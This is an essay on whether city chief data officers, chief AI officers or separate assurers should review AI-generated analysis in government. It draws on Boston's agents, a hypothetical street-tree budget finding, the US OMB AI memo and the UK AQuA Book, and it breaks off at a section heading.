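# Chief data officers as reviewers of AI-generated analysis in government

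## What city data offices do and what AI-generated analysis changes

A chief data officer (CDO) is the official responsible for how a government manages, shares and analyses its data. In a city, the data include building permits, property records and residents' complaints to 311, the non-emergency line that many US cities run for problems such as potholes and graffiti. A CDO usually has a small staff, called the data office. Some of them form an analytics team, which answers other departments' questions, such as where the graffiti hotspots are, how long a permit takes and whether a new programme worked.

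Since 2023, city staff have also been putting such questions to AI systems. The results are AI-generated analysis, meaning any finding, estimate, summary or report that an AI system has wholly or largely produced from data or documents. This analysis can be very good, but it can also be wrong in ways that a busy department head will not notice, so somebody has to decide which findings may inform a budget or a work schedule. The data office seems a natural candidate because its staff know the data, although its job developed around other tasks.

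### The post and its neighbours

Chicago usually gets credit for appointing the first city CDO. The City of Chicago's *Mayor-elect Emanuel Names Chicago's Technology Leadership Team* (2011) announced Brett Goldstein for the new role, and University of Chicago News' *Chicago Harris names Brett Goldstein inaugural Fellow in Urban Science* describes the appointment as the first of its kind. New Orleans has a competing claim because Oliver Wise started much the same work there in 2010 as director of the Office of Performance and Accountability, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication.

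The role spread slowly at first. Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis, recalls in *The Growing Role of the City-Level Chief Data Officer* that Tom Schenk, then Chicago's CDO, called in 2016 to propose a working group. By Goldsmith's account, Schenk and six counterparts in other cities were the only local-government CDOs at the time. They became the Civic Analytics Network, a peer group based at Harvard. About a year later, *Becoming a Leading CDO*, published by Data-Smart City Solutions, the Harvard programme that Goldsmith directs, put the number of US cities with a CDO at more than 20. Some of the increase may reflect differences in counting, since Smart Cities Dive reached nearly two dozen by including people in similar "data director" roles. It also cited a survey of mayors in which 49% of respondents, from about 78 cities, had dedicated data staff,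 so such staff were evidently more common than CDOs. Sari Ladin-Sienne, a former CDO of Los Angeles, told Goldsmith that many places still had neither in 2024.

By law, San Francisco's CDO has eleven duties, which include drafting the rules for open data (data that the city publishes for anyone to use), maintaining the open data website and helping to set data standards. The eighth duty is to help departments analyse city data so that they make better decisions. The *Data Management Policy* (2019) of the city's Committee on Information Technology, which the city amended in October 2025, adds an annual inventory of datasets, template agreements for sharing data and minimum standards of data quality. Neither list of duties includes checking another department's analysis. Under the policy, people who use the data should read the documentation and understand the data's limits for themselves.

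The analytical work can still be large. A report by the City of Boston (2024) describes an analytics team that had 17 members in 2023 and worked with 65% of city departments that year. For the department that removes vandalism, the team traced trends in 311 requests, located hotspots and built a tool that ranks the backlog by weighted criteria. For the monthly meetings on basic services, it compared the city's index of sidewalk conditions with the number of 311 requests about sidewalks. This comparison is sensible because a street can have terrible paving and few complaints. The team also ran experiments and quasi-experiments (comparisons that imitate an experiment where random assignment isn't possible) to test whether programmes funded by federal pandemic-recovery money had worked.

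The CDO is easily confused with three other officials. The chief information officer (CIO) runs the city's networks, its software and the systems that hold its data. According to the National League of Cities' *As AI Spreads Through City Hall, Chief AI Officers Emerge* (2026), a chief AI officer sets the rules for AI and oversees the deployment and evaluation of pilot projects. An auditor checks, usually after the fact, whether departments followed the rules.

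In practice, these roles overlap. Seattle put its first AI officer inside the information technology department in late 2025, while Denver gave its CIO the AI role as well, as StateScoop's *AI added to Denver CIO's title* (2025) reported. Boston had a CDO and a 17-person analytics team, but its CIO, Santiago Garces, became the public face of AI analysis.

### From Code Interpreter to agents

In May 2023, the city of Boston published interim guidelines that encouraged staff to experiment with generative AI but left them responsible for the results. *Boston looks to boost employee productivity with generative AI guidance* (Route Fifty, 2023) quotes the guidelines as stating that technology "does not excuse our judgment nor our accountability." On 6 July, OpenAI began to release Code Interpreter, an add-on for ChatGPT. *Testing out ChatGPT's new Code Interpreter* (Clewley, 2023) explained that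 users could now upload a data file and have ChatGPT write and run code to clean, analyse or chart the data, or to build a predictive model.

Garces and his staff tried generative AI on 311 records. According to Garces and Goldsmith, in *Boston experimented with using generative AI for governing. It went surprisingly well*, the city uploaded the data and asked the tool to suggest interesting analyses, and it proposed a time series and a comparison between neighbourhoods. A member of staff then made a request in plain English, the model wrote a program, and a computer ran the program on the 311 file to produce a graph or map. The staff also used the tool to look more closely at graffiti.

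Garces and Goldsmith describe officials spending less time on the mechanics of computing and more on patterns such as differences in service between neighbourhoods. They thought that employees with no technical background could do the same after a little training. But they added that public workforces would need better data skills to verify that a tool was following the right steps. If checking an analysis takes an analyst's skills, an employee without those skills can produce one but has no good way of knowing whether to believe it.

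In *The Nuances of Governing With AI*, Goldsmith and Yang likened the tool to a junior data analyst and warned that its mistakes on harder tasks, such as statistical modelling, are often not obvious. They therefore expected CDOs and their teams to do more of the reviewing. The data can also be biased, which better software would not fix. In the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast *Redefining City Governance with Generative AI*, Garces calls 311 complaints a biased dataset because they come only from people who have the time to complain and feel comfortable doing so.

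In 2023 a person had to find the right file, download it, upload it and think of the next request. In late 2026 an AI agent, a system that uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps, can do all of that from a single question. Boston built its version in two layers. In October 2025 the city launched a server that uses the model context protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an AI model to outside data. The server let a model search the open data portal, read what each field in a dataset means, and query the data directly. StateScoop's *Boston's CIO wants the public — and other city governments — to use his…* describes the agents that Garces then wrote to work on top of the server. An "orchestrator" reads the question and chooses which other agents to run and in what order. One frames the problem, others analyse the data, benchmark the city's performance or write up the findings,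 and each passes its output to the next.

Garces wrote the instructions for these agents in ordinary language, condensing them from handbooks that teach policy analysis, one of them about 50 pages long. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, Garces describes asking the system how the city could deal better with snow and having it compare periods, neighbourhoods and response times across years without further prompting. Garces concedes that AI tools can be unreliable and that people who word their prompts differently get different answers. The server is partly meant to fix this by making the model follow a set pattern whenever it fetches data.

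The aim, StateScoop reports, is to give these agents to every city employee who has completed the responsible-AI training, so that frontline staff can do "mayor-level" analysis without waiting for a data analyst. Boston's analytics team was already moving in this direction before agents were available. In its report on 2023, the team announced a move from handling every request centrally to training other departments, because it did not want to become a bottleneck.

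Sending requests through the analytics team created a bottleneck, but it also meant that someone who knew the 311 data examined the analysis closely, because that person was producing it. An AI agent removes the wait, and also removes that scrutiny unless the city deliberately restores it. Cities produced bad analysis before AI, but AI lets them produce much more analysis and lets people request it while knowing much less about the data.

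### What it means to check an analysis

"Sign-off" is used loosely for three acts that different people may perform. Reviewing an analysis means examining it and reporting how far one can rely on it. Approving it means permitting its use in a decision, which takes authority more than statistical skill. Contesting it means formally challenging the finding or its use, from inside or outside the government. A data analyst can review a finding without having the power to block it, and a department head can approve one after reading only the summary. A residents' group can contest a finding that both the analyst and the department head favored.

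The legal basis of the CDO's post matters most for approval. Most US states now have a CDO, and Route Fifty's *State data officers call for better funding and more clarity* (2025) reported a survey in which 44% of respondents said that a statute had established the post, while about a quarter said that their government had used no formal method. A CDO with no formal mandate can still send a department a list of doubts about a finding, but will find it harder to stop the department from using it.

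A city can review an AI tool or the analysis produced with it. In tool review, the city decides whether staff may use an AI system at all, usually once and before anyone starts. In output review, it decides whether a particular analysis is fit to inform a decision. The generative AI policy that the City of Boston updated in March 2026 mostly covers tool review. Staff may use city-approved tools, which come with a contract that secures basic privacy and security, for data of low or medium sensitivity. They may use tools that the city developed itself for any data, but may not use anything outside the city's AI inventory for city work. The policy also bans some uses, such as deciding who is eligible for a benefit. The employee who used the tool keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the analysis. Departments can add stricter rules, but the policy does not require a second person to look at a finding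 before it informs a decision.

An approved tool can still produce a wrong analysis because, according to Boston's policy, generative AI is probabilistic and its output can't be predicted the way a calculator's can. Approval covers questions about the product, such as where the data go and what the vendor has promised, but not whether a particular answer about sidewalks used the right years. Two employees can also get different findings from the same approved tool by wording the same question differently, and the inventory doesn't help them choose between the findings.

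The most useful vocabulary for output review comes from the UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the government's guidance on the quality of analysis. It divides the work among a commissioner, an analyst, an assurer and an approver. It also distinguishes verification, which is checking whether an analysis is free of error and meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the analysis is appropriate for the purpose it is being used for.

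To see the difference between verification and validation, suppose an agent counts 311 reports of graffiti by neighbourhood and gets every count right. The analysis passes verification. It probably also passes validation if the city wants to know where its cleaning crews have the most reports to answer. But it may well fail validation if the city wants to know where the graffiti is, because, as Garces pointed out, the reports show where people complain. A reviewer therefore cannot validate the analysis without knowing what decision it is for.

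The AQuA Book treats AI models as black boxes, systems whose inner workings people cannot see or easily understand. That is true of the model, but when an agent analyses data by writing code, anyone who reads code can check it line by line. This helps a good deal with verification but less with validation, because an analysis can have correct code and still answer the wrong question.

### An example: street trees

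A hypothetical case brings these problems together. Goldsmith and Yang mention, as something cities might study with the time that AI saves, how spending on streetscapes relates to 311 calls about trees. Imagine, then, a city that doubled its spending on street trees in ten neighbourhoods. Two years later the parks director asks an AI agent whether the money did any good. The agent finds the budget data and the 311 data, joins them by neighbourhood, and reports that complaints about trees in the ten neighbourhoods fell from 1,000 a year to 800. Spending on street trees, it concludes, reduced 311 complaints by 20%. (All the figures are invented.)

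This could be true, but the analysis could also be wrong at almost any point, starting with the data. Cities sometimes replace their 311 systems, as Boston recently did with one that had run for more than a decade, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*. If the new system files a fallen branch under "storm debris" where the old one filed it under "trees", tree complaints drop even though nothing has changed on the street. The spending data may also mislead, for instance if the ledger records when the city paid the contractor but the planting came a year later.

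The method is another concern, because the agent compared the ten neighbourhoods only with their own past. If complaints in similar neighbourhoods that got no extra money also fell, from 1,000 to 830, that would be a 17% drop without new spending, leaving 3 percentage points rather than 20 to attribute to the trees. Or the city might have picked the ten because their complaints had been unusually high that year. Unusually high numbers tend to fall back by themselves, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The agent also had to choose which complaint types to count, which years to compare and whether to adjust for the weather. These choices make up the estimate's specification. A different set might have given a drop of 20% or 3%, or even a rise, but the parks director sees only one number.

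Even if the 20% figure is correct, fewer complaints don't necessarily mean healthier trees or happier residents, because people stop complaining both when the problem goes away and when they decide that nobody is listening. The figure also doesn't show whether planting or pruning made the difference, which the director would need to know before asking for more of either.

Some relevant information may also be missing from every dataset. Goldsmith and Yang point out that a city employee on a truck in a neighbourhood understands things about it that officials downtown do not and that an algorithm does not capture. In the tree case, a crew supervisor might remember that the power company cut back every tree along its lines that spring in four of the ten neighbourhoods. That information could overturn the finding, but only if someone asked the supervisor.

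A reviewer who reran the agent's code would catch a bad join or a wrong sum. If the code had no such errors, the rerun would produce 20% again, and the reviewer would have verified the figure without checking for most of the problems above.

The parks director wants to include the 20% finding in next year's budget request. The tool is in the inventory, the code ran and the chart is clear. Who should decide whether such a finding may be used? It could be the director alone, the CDO, an analyst who had no part in the work, or an office outside the administration.

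## The case for an officer inside the administration as reviewer

The CDO has the most support as reviewer among people who work with city data, though many of those people are CDOs themselves. In *The Nuances of Governing With AI*, Goldsmith and Yang expected CDOs and their analytics teams to play a larger role in "arbitrating and reviewing AI-driven analysis." They wrote the column after talking with the CDOs in the Civic Analytics Network, and people tend to expect their own jobs to grow. Their reasons are still worth taking seriously, though some are better than others.

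A CDO who arbitrates has to settle a disagreement, not just report what may be wrong with the parks director's 20% finding. Suppose the crew supervisor thinks complaints fell because the power company cut back the trees, while the agent's report attributes the whole drop to the city's spending. Somebody has to decide which account goes into the budget request, or how to combine them. Goldsmith and Yang bring in the CDO when a city has to weigh an AI tool's results against what its employees know from experience.

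### What a data office brings to the job

The most obvious reason to choose the CDO is statistical skill. Goldsmith and Yang point out that ChatGPT doesn't fully grasp the intention behind a request, so the user has to frame the question well. The parks director asked whether the money did any good. An analyst would also have asked about similar neighbourhoods that got no money, a comparison that shrinks the estimated effect to 3 percentage points. The agent could have run that comparison in minutes, but someone had to know to ask for it. An analyst could then drop a complaint type, shift the years or leave out the neighbourhood with the biggest fall to see how much the estimate moves.

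A data office also tends to know how its data was produced. If fallen branches moved to another category when the city changed its 311 system, the field description may not mention it, but someone who looked after the dataset at the time would probably remember. In a Data-Smart City Solutions article on the growth of the CDO's role, Goldsmith recalls that the first CDOs spent much of their time finding usable data and opening it up. The job now also includes negotiating data-sharing agreements. This work teaches people which datasets are odd. In a conversation with Goldsmith and Garces that Data-Smart City Solutions published, another speaker called generative AI an assistant whose results people need to verify, and thought that specialists in 311 data or in working with communities made useful checks.

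How much the office knows will vary. The Center for Digital Government's *Navigating the Future of Data* cites a 2024 survey of CIOs and CDOs across 46 states, nearly 80% of which lacked a data quality programme. Cities may do better or worse. A CDO without such a programme has to rely on what colleagues remember.

Street-level knowledge, the reason Goldsmith and Yang discuss most, is the weakest reason for choosing a CDO, because the people who have it work in the field, away from the downtown data office. A CDO does deal with other departments more than most officials do. The article on the CDO's role mentions training staff and working with procurement officers, and it warns that the work can't be siloed. But those dealings are mostly with office staff, and the supervisor who remembers the power company's pruning may never have met anyone from the data office.

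A city could adopt a rule that the CDO passes no finding about a service until a person who delivers the service has read it and commented on it. This would take a crew supervisor perhaps a quarter of an hour. It would also let the CDO arbitrate objections that at present would most likely never reach the person writing the budget request.

Another argument for a data officer as reviewer is that the officer works inside the government. In a law article on how agencies use algorithms, Amit Haim argues that legislatures and courts lack the capacity, insight and perspective to hold agencies meaningfully to account. Haim sees an algorithm as part of how an organisation works, so outsiders who look only at the technology will miss a good deal. The argument concerns algorithms that agencies run as part of their administration, but it seems to apply even more strongly to a single finding. A court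 might review a benefits algorithm that has run for years, but it is very unlikely to hear about a chart in a parks budget before the council has voted on the money. A colleague in the data office can see the draft the same week, look at records that the city can't publish, and send back questions while there is still time to change the answer.

### Accountable discretion

*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) later provided some theoretical support for keeping the judgment in-house. It starts from an old tension in public administration between discretion and accountability. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among possible courses of action, including doing nothing. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify that choice to somebody who has the power to question it. The more officials fit decisions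 to particular cases, the less alike the decisions look and the harder it is for an auditor to hold them all to one standard. Tighter rules make the auditor's work easier but rule out sensible exceptions.

Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can ease this trade-off by giving frontline staff better information for their judgments and leaving a record that supervisors can examine. They draw the trade-off as a boundary that AI could push outward, giving a city more discretion and more accountability at once. They use the term "accountable discretion" for the ability to use judgment flexibly while keeping transparency and ethical control. Goldsmith had used the phrase in 2014, in work with Susan Crawford on data-driven government.

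In the tree case, discretion means the parks director is free to request money based on the 20% figure, and accountability means the director must explain to the budget office why the figure is good enough. A log of the agent's queries would help with the explanation because it would show which complaint types the agent counted and which years it compared, but it wouldn't show whether those were the right choices. The outward shift is therefore real for verification but much more doubtful for validation, and most of the problems with the tree finding concern validation.

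The paper proposes five principles for reaching accountable discretion:

1. Staff in every role should get AI tools and the training to use them.
2. Cities should reform civil service rules and union agreements so that new tasks, such as evaluating a model, become part of somebody's job.
3. Cities should govern their data well, which includes protecting privacy, auditing datasets and recording where the data came from.
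4. Human judgment should remain the final authority, with procedures for questioning and overriding an AI system.
5. Residents should be able to understand the systems that affect them and to influence how the city designs, monitors and improves them.

The fourth principle comes closest to output review. Under it, a city would first write down which decisions AI may be used in, based on the stakes and how easily the city could reverse each decision. It would then review its systems regularly. Officials would also have a channel for overriding or flagging questionable outputs without penalty, a way to record why they departed from them, and a committee to hear contested cases. For a reviewer, the protection from penalty may be the most useful of these, because a junior analyst takes a risk by questioning a figure the director favours.

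Goldsmith and Yang don't assign this job to a CDO in any of their principles. Under the third, they suggest that a data-stewardship team or similar office could make sure departments carry out audits, validation routines and ethical reviews consistently, and they cite San José's Digital Privacy Office, Barcelona's Municipal Data Office and Boston's Department of Innovation and Technology as examples. The first principle counts somewhat against a central reviewer. Goldsmith and Yang worry that AI will favour people who already have technical skills, moving power towards managers and central offices, and they don't want expertise to concentrate in a few technically fluent units. A data office that judged every department's analysis would be such a unit. Boston's plan to train other departments reduces this conflict, since trained staff could handle the easy checks and send only the hard ones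 to the central office.

The paper is conceptual and tests none of this. Its examples come from other researchers' work, and the most relevant is SALER, a system that the regional government of Valencia, in Spain, uses to look for irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants treat each SALER alert as a starting point, which they are free to interpret or override, and they tell the IT staff which risk indicators need refining. People inside the administration are therefore reviewing the system's output, one alert at a time. But the inspectors had difficulty interpreting the model's logic and were unsure who was responsible. They also had an easier task than a reviewer of the tree finding would have, because an inspector who doubts an alert can look into the contract concerned, while no file records whether the trees reduced complaints.

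A Danish example gives some support to reviewing in a group. Job centre caseworkers who received predictions of long-term unemployment discussed borderline cases together to calibrate how they read the scores. But caseworkers also noted that the scores drew attention to "easier" clients, a problem with how people used the predictions that could arise even if every prediction were accurate. Goldsmith and Yang call for empirical research and suggest using records from city software, such as Boston's 311 system, to study when staff follow, change or contest an algorithm's recommendation. Until someone does that research, the five principles are best read as guidance for designing a review process, since they don't show that a data office would review well.

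### Chief AI officers and combined posts

The main alternative to the CDO as reviewer is the chief AI officer. Seattle and Louisville both appointed one in late 2025, and according to the National League of Cities, both recruited from the private sector. Seattle's Lisa Qian oversees AI governance, technical architecture, workforce training and coordination between departments. City leaders described the post as a way to get clearer standards and accountability rather than to deploy AI quickly. Louisville's Pamela McKnight coordinates AI work across the city alongside the IT leadership.

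These duties cover tools and the rules for using them, but not the review of what the tools produce. In its first AI pilot, for example, Louisville is testing whether AI tools can use the city's own codes and data to find bottlenecks in permitting and development review, and it plans to publish what it learns. If a tool reported that most delays begin with the fire department's inspection, that finding would be AI-generated analysis, and it could be wrong, perhaps because the fire department is the only office that records its dates properly. Evaluators might find the tool helpful overall without ever testing that claim. A recruit from a technology company would know a lot about the model but, at first, very little about how each department records its dates.

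In Denver, the CIO also holds the AI role. A CIO who runs the city's software can presumably cut off a tool that causes problems, while another official would have to request this in writing. But the arrangement does not bring the city closer to reviewing findings, and it adds work to a post that already covers networks, security and contracts. The National League of Cities notes that other cities have added AI oversight to an existing IT or data role, or have relied on temporary fellowships and working groups. Most have no dedicated AI lead.

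A working group, or a more formal board, can bring together a lawyer, a budget analyst and someone from parks. This works well for deciding whether the city should buy a product, because the decision comes up once and affects everybody. It works less well for reviewing single findings, because a board that meets once a month can't look at every chart an agent produces between meetings, and members who know a lot about trees may know little about statistical problems such as regression to the mean. The board could still arbitrate the few cases where a reviewer and a department can't agree.

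Of the three offices, the data office is closest to the actual findings, because its staff already work with departments on particular questions. The chief AI officer and the CIO have more control over the tools. A city that wants to review both tools and output could reasonably assign the tools to the AI officer and the output to the CDO, but it would have to put the duty to review output in writing, because neither job normally includes it.

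### The federal officers

The US federal government has put more of these roles in writing and divided them among more people. Congress created three of the posts in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act). A federal CDO looks after the agency's data. An evaluation officer assesses the quality, methods and independence of the agency's evaluations, which are studies of whether its programmes work. A statistical official advises on statistical techniques. Data Foundation's *Embracing a New Frontier* (2024) describes CDOs moving into AI, on the grounds that a reliable AI tool needs reliable data.

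Congress treated managing data and judging studies as separate jobs, which complicates the case for the CDO. In a federal agency, the question of whether trees reduced complaints would fall more naturally to the evaluation officer, because it is about whether a programme worked. A city data office may do both jobs, as Boston's has, but a CDO whose background is in open data and data standards may have no training in evaluation.

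The AI posts are based on a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer if it didn't have one. At least 57 agencies had already appointed one by July 2024 under the Biden administration's earlier memo, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An agency may give the role to its CDO if that person has significant expertise in AI. The larger agencies must also convene an AI governance board.

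The memo's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or government services, health and public safety. Before using such a system, the agency tests it and writes an assessment of its purpose, expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system then reads the assessment and notes any gaps. Those comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. If a system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

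| Post or body | Who fills it | What it examines | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief data officer | A nonpolitical employee whom the agency head designates | How the agency manages and shares data | No stated power over findings |
| Evaluation officer | A senior employee whom the agency head designates | The agency's evaluations as a body of work | No stated power over a single finding |
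| Statistical official | The head of the agency's statistical unit or, if it has none, a senior expert | Statistical methods, as an adviser | Nothing |
| Chief AI officer | An official whom the agency head designates, possibly the CDO | AI uses, above all high-impact ones | Can refuse a pilot or a waiver, or reclassify a use as high-impact |
| AI governance board | Senior officials, with a chair at deputy secretary level | AI across the agency | No stated veto |
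| Independent reviewer | Someone in the agency who took no part in development | The impact assessment | Nothing, but the signing official must receive the comments |
| Official who accepts the risk | A trained official at the lowest appropriate level | The assessment and the reviewer's comments | Can decline to sign |

The memo encourages agencies to let an official who is accountable for the programme's results accept the risk. In a city, that would be the parks director, not the CDO. The chief AI officer can still waive a requirement after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate that decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

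The OMB memo M-25-21 appears still to be in force in December 2026. Agencies had until April to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August the Office of Personnel Management was still sorting AI uses by whether they needed the extra scrutiny. The office concluded that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't. This is a generous reading, since the OMB memo presumes that AI used to screen applicants is high-impact, and it probably depends on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the hiring decision or merely one input. Officials' titles may be less stable than their duties. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that in October the department extended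 President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence," to official titles but left legal language unchanged.

Still, the federal rules mostly require reviews of tools. If a federal agency had produced the tree study, its budget for street trees would probably not significantly affect anybody's rights or safety, so the AI wouldn't count as high-impact and nobody would have to write an assessment. The study might even fall outside the memo, because the memo doesn't govern the use of AI to carry out applied research, which it defines as original investigation into how to meet a specific practical aim. A study of whether planting trees reduces complaints arguably fits that definition.

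Even where the strict rules apply, the official signs once for a use that may then produce thousands of outputs. The memo does call for periodic human review after that, and for operators with enough training to interpret the outputs. It also leaves in place OMB's separate standards for information that agencies disseminate, which might cover a published finding but would not cover one in an internal budget paper. The evaluation officer comes closest to reviewing outputs, but the Evidence Act requires that officer to assess the agency's evaluations as a portfolio and doesn't require anyone to clear a finding before a manager uses it.

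### When the office reviews its own work

A data office often helps produce the analysis it would review. Boston's analytics team has worked with most city departments, and the city's CIO wrote the instructions for its agents. If those instructions lead an agent to compare neighbourhoods only with their own past, a colleague who learned policy analysis from the same handbooks may see nothing wrong with the result.

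A reviewer's enthusiasm for AI is a less obvious problem than authorship. Ladin-Sienne, the former Los Angeles CDO, thinks that every city needs an advocate who creates an appetite for decisions based on data. The federal government has gone further with its AI officers, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the OMB memo describes their roles as redefined to serve as "change agents and AI advocates." The same officers set up the process for independent review and can waive the minimum practices. An official whose success depends on departments adopting AI will be reluctant to report that the city's new AI agents produce bad findings, especially in the first year.

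AI partly solves the problem of independence. When the analytics team did all the analysis, it couldn't review any of it independently. Now the parks director can get a finding from an agent, and the team can review work it didn't produce. This holds only if the team didn't build the agent or prepare the dataset, but a team as large as Boston's could record who did that work and assign the review to someone else. Under the federal rule for impact assessments, the reviewer likewise belongs to the agency but had no part in the development.

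Small offices can't assign the review to someone who didn't help build the tool. State CDOs often have little or no staff, according to the Center for Digital Government's paper, which puts the number of states with a CDO at about half, lower than some other counts. A CDO who works alone and helped build the tool would have to borrow a reviewer from another department or a neighbouring city. Enthusiasm is harder to avoid by changing reviewers, because everybody in the office may share it. If a separate chief AI officer promotes AI and the CDO reviews its output, the CDO has less reason to protect the AI officer's reputation. A city that gives both roles to the CDO loses that benefit.

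### Advice without a veto

Most of the officials described above can give advice on a finding but can't stop anyone from using it. The parks director could read the CDO's note about the missing comparison group and still put 20% in the budget request. A review that people can ignore may also do harm if the phrase "reviewed by the data office" makes a bad number look credible. Goldsmith and Yang describe a similar danger in the review of AI systems, where audits without independence or rigorous methods can give false assurance and documentation can become symbolic.

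A veto also has drawbacks. The CDO would be deciding what a department may argue in its own budget request without being responsible for the trees. Departments would wait for permission, as they once waited for analysis, and some would stop sending their findings. Reviewers might also become reluctant to veto anything important, or too quick to veto small things. For many findings, a caveat is enough. The tree figure could go into the request as "complaints fell 20%, against 17% in similar neighbourhoods," and the budget office could judge it for itself.

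The federal handling of impact assessments suggests a middle course. The independent reviewer can't block anything, but the reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs, and they stay in the file. A city could require the same for some findings, such as those that support budget requests above a set amount. The CDO would attach a note to the finding, and a director who disagreed would have to explain why in writing. The budget office could refuse to consider a finding without a note. This would give the CDO considerable practical influence while leaving the decision with the people who answer for the programme.

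A written objection works less well when the damage would be hard to reverse. If a finding will decide which clinics close, an objection in the file does little for the patients. For tools, the federal rules address this by requiring an agency to stop a high-impact use that falls short of the minimum practices. A city could give its reviewer a similar power to hold back a high-stakes finding until someone senior has heard both sides, much like Goldsmith and Yang's committee for contested cases. The power would need to come from an ordinance or an executive order.

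### Working for the mayor

The CDO and the parks director usually both belong to the mayor's administration. Suppose the mayor campaigned on street trees. The director wants the 20% figure, the mayor's press office wants it even more, and the CDO has to tell them that the number is probably closer to 3%. Even if no one gives an improper order, a CDO who wants to keep the mayor's confidence can ask for one fewer comparison, or write "promising but preliminary" where "unsupported" would be accurate, and nobody outside the office would know.

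There are two decent replies. First, the CDO still has less at stake than the director, who asked for the money, chose the question and will run the expanded programme. Moving the review from the parks department to the data office removes the closest conflict of interest, even if the mayor's remains. Second, bad news can be useful to mayors. A mayor who doubles the tree budget again because of a false number may face an embarrassing audit two years later, and would rather hear about the problem in private now. On routine findings, such as where to send the graffiti crews, the mayor has no preferred answer and mainly wants the crews in the right place. Most of what a data office would review is probably routine.

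Some protections would make a reviewer inside the administration more independent. The Evidence Act requires a federal CDO to be a nonpolitical appointee, and agencies must choose their evaluation officers without regard to political affiliation. A city could adopt similar rules, or publish the CDO's notes alongside the budget so that council members and reporters could read them. Publication is probably the stronger protection, because it lets others see when a reviewer has been too lenient. But the agency head still designates the federal officers, and an administration that can choose a reviewer can usually find an agreeable one. In the few cases where the mayor's reputation depends on the finding, a reviewer inside the administration should not have the final say, and the argument for a separate body such as New York's oversight office is strongest.

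## The case for separating the analyst, the assurer and the approver

If a city makes the CDO, the chief AI officer or a board its reviewer, every finding goes to the same office, even when that office helped produce it. The city could instead assign a set of duties for each analysis, with different people holding them on different occasions. Somebody who hadn't worked on the parks director's 20% figure would have to check it, and somebody would have to sign it off. It would matter less whether those people worked in the data office or the budget office.

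The fullest statement of this view is the UK Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book, which grew out of an expensive mistake. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, after officials found errors in how it had calculated the financial backing bidders should provide. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, then reviewed how departments checked their models. A working group that followed the review compiled the book, which first appeared in 2015.

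The June 2025 edition added guidance on AI and other black boxes, models shared by many users, and work by contractors. One of its 15 contributors remarks in the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) that large language models improved significantly after the team began work. The contributor was discussing editing, but the timing also affects the advice. Much of the AI guidance seems written for a model that a department trains to make one kind of prediction repeatedly, whereas the parks director put a single question to a general-purpose agent.

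The book is guidance, but it is backed by the UK Government's *GovS 010* (2025), which sets mandatory and advisory rules for analysis in central government. These rules apply to anyone who carries out analysis for the government, "whether they are an analyst or not", and cover both internal and published papers, whatever the method. If the parks director worked in a UK ministry, they would cover the 20% figure. That is an advantage over the US federal memo on AI, which would probably not cover the tree study at all.

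### Four roles

The commissioner requests the analysis and uses it. The analyst designs and carries out the work. The assurer examines what the analyst did and adds further checks. The approver scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checking was good enough. A team can fill any of these roles, but one named person must be accountable for each. The book divides a project into four stages and gives each role tasks at every stage.

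| Stage | Commissioner | Analyst | Assurer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Explains the problem, the constraints and how much uncertainty the decision can bear; signs the specification document | Writes that document, including the acceptable risk and the level of assurance | May check that the scoping was thorough enough | Confirms that people and plans for the checking are in place |
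| Design | Confirms that the approach will meet the need | Plans the method and the checks, and leaves time for them | Reviews the plan and may suggest changes | Often does little on small projects; may check procedures on critical ones |
| Analysis | Answers questions and reviews changes of method | Does the work, tests it and records both | Reviews the analyst's tests, runs more and reports errors | Keeps track of progress |
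| Delivery | Uses the results as specified and within their limits | Explains the limits and answers challenges | Reports on the state of the checking, including the handling of uncertainty | Reviews the evidence, challenges the analyst and signs off |

The assurer's work starts well before there are findings to review. An assurer who reads the plan can point out a missing comparison group when adding one takes only one more sentence. Raising the same problem after the finished chart has reached the budget office embarrasses everyone involved.

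### Who has to be independent of whom

The AQuA Book requires that the assurer and the analyst "shall be independent", using "shall" for requirements that apply in all circumstances. Analysts must still test their own work, but that doesn't count as formal assurance. How independent the assurer should be depends on the importance, size and complexity of the analysis. A colleague at the next desk might be enough for a simple count, while a risky and complicated model may need an external audit.

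One person can combine the other roles, particularly for quick or simple analysis, so the parks director could both request the tree study and approve it. An assurer who found the 17% fall in similar neighbourhoods would then be reporting it to the person with the most reason to overlook it. A city that borrowed the scheme would do well to add a rule that nobody may approve an analysis supporting their own request for money.

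The UK Government's standard makes this problem slightly worse, because it holds the assurer accountable to the commissioner and lists no separate approver. This arrangement makes sense when the commissioner wants to know the answer, since that person will suffer most from relying on a bad one, but less sense when the commissioner has already chosen the answer. The standard provides some protection by calling for at least three levels of assurance: analysts test their inputs and procedures, skilled peers outside operational management review the work, and independent bodies audit it where appropriate. The book also requires the assurer to report the state of the checking to the approver as well as the commissioner.

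### How much checking is enough

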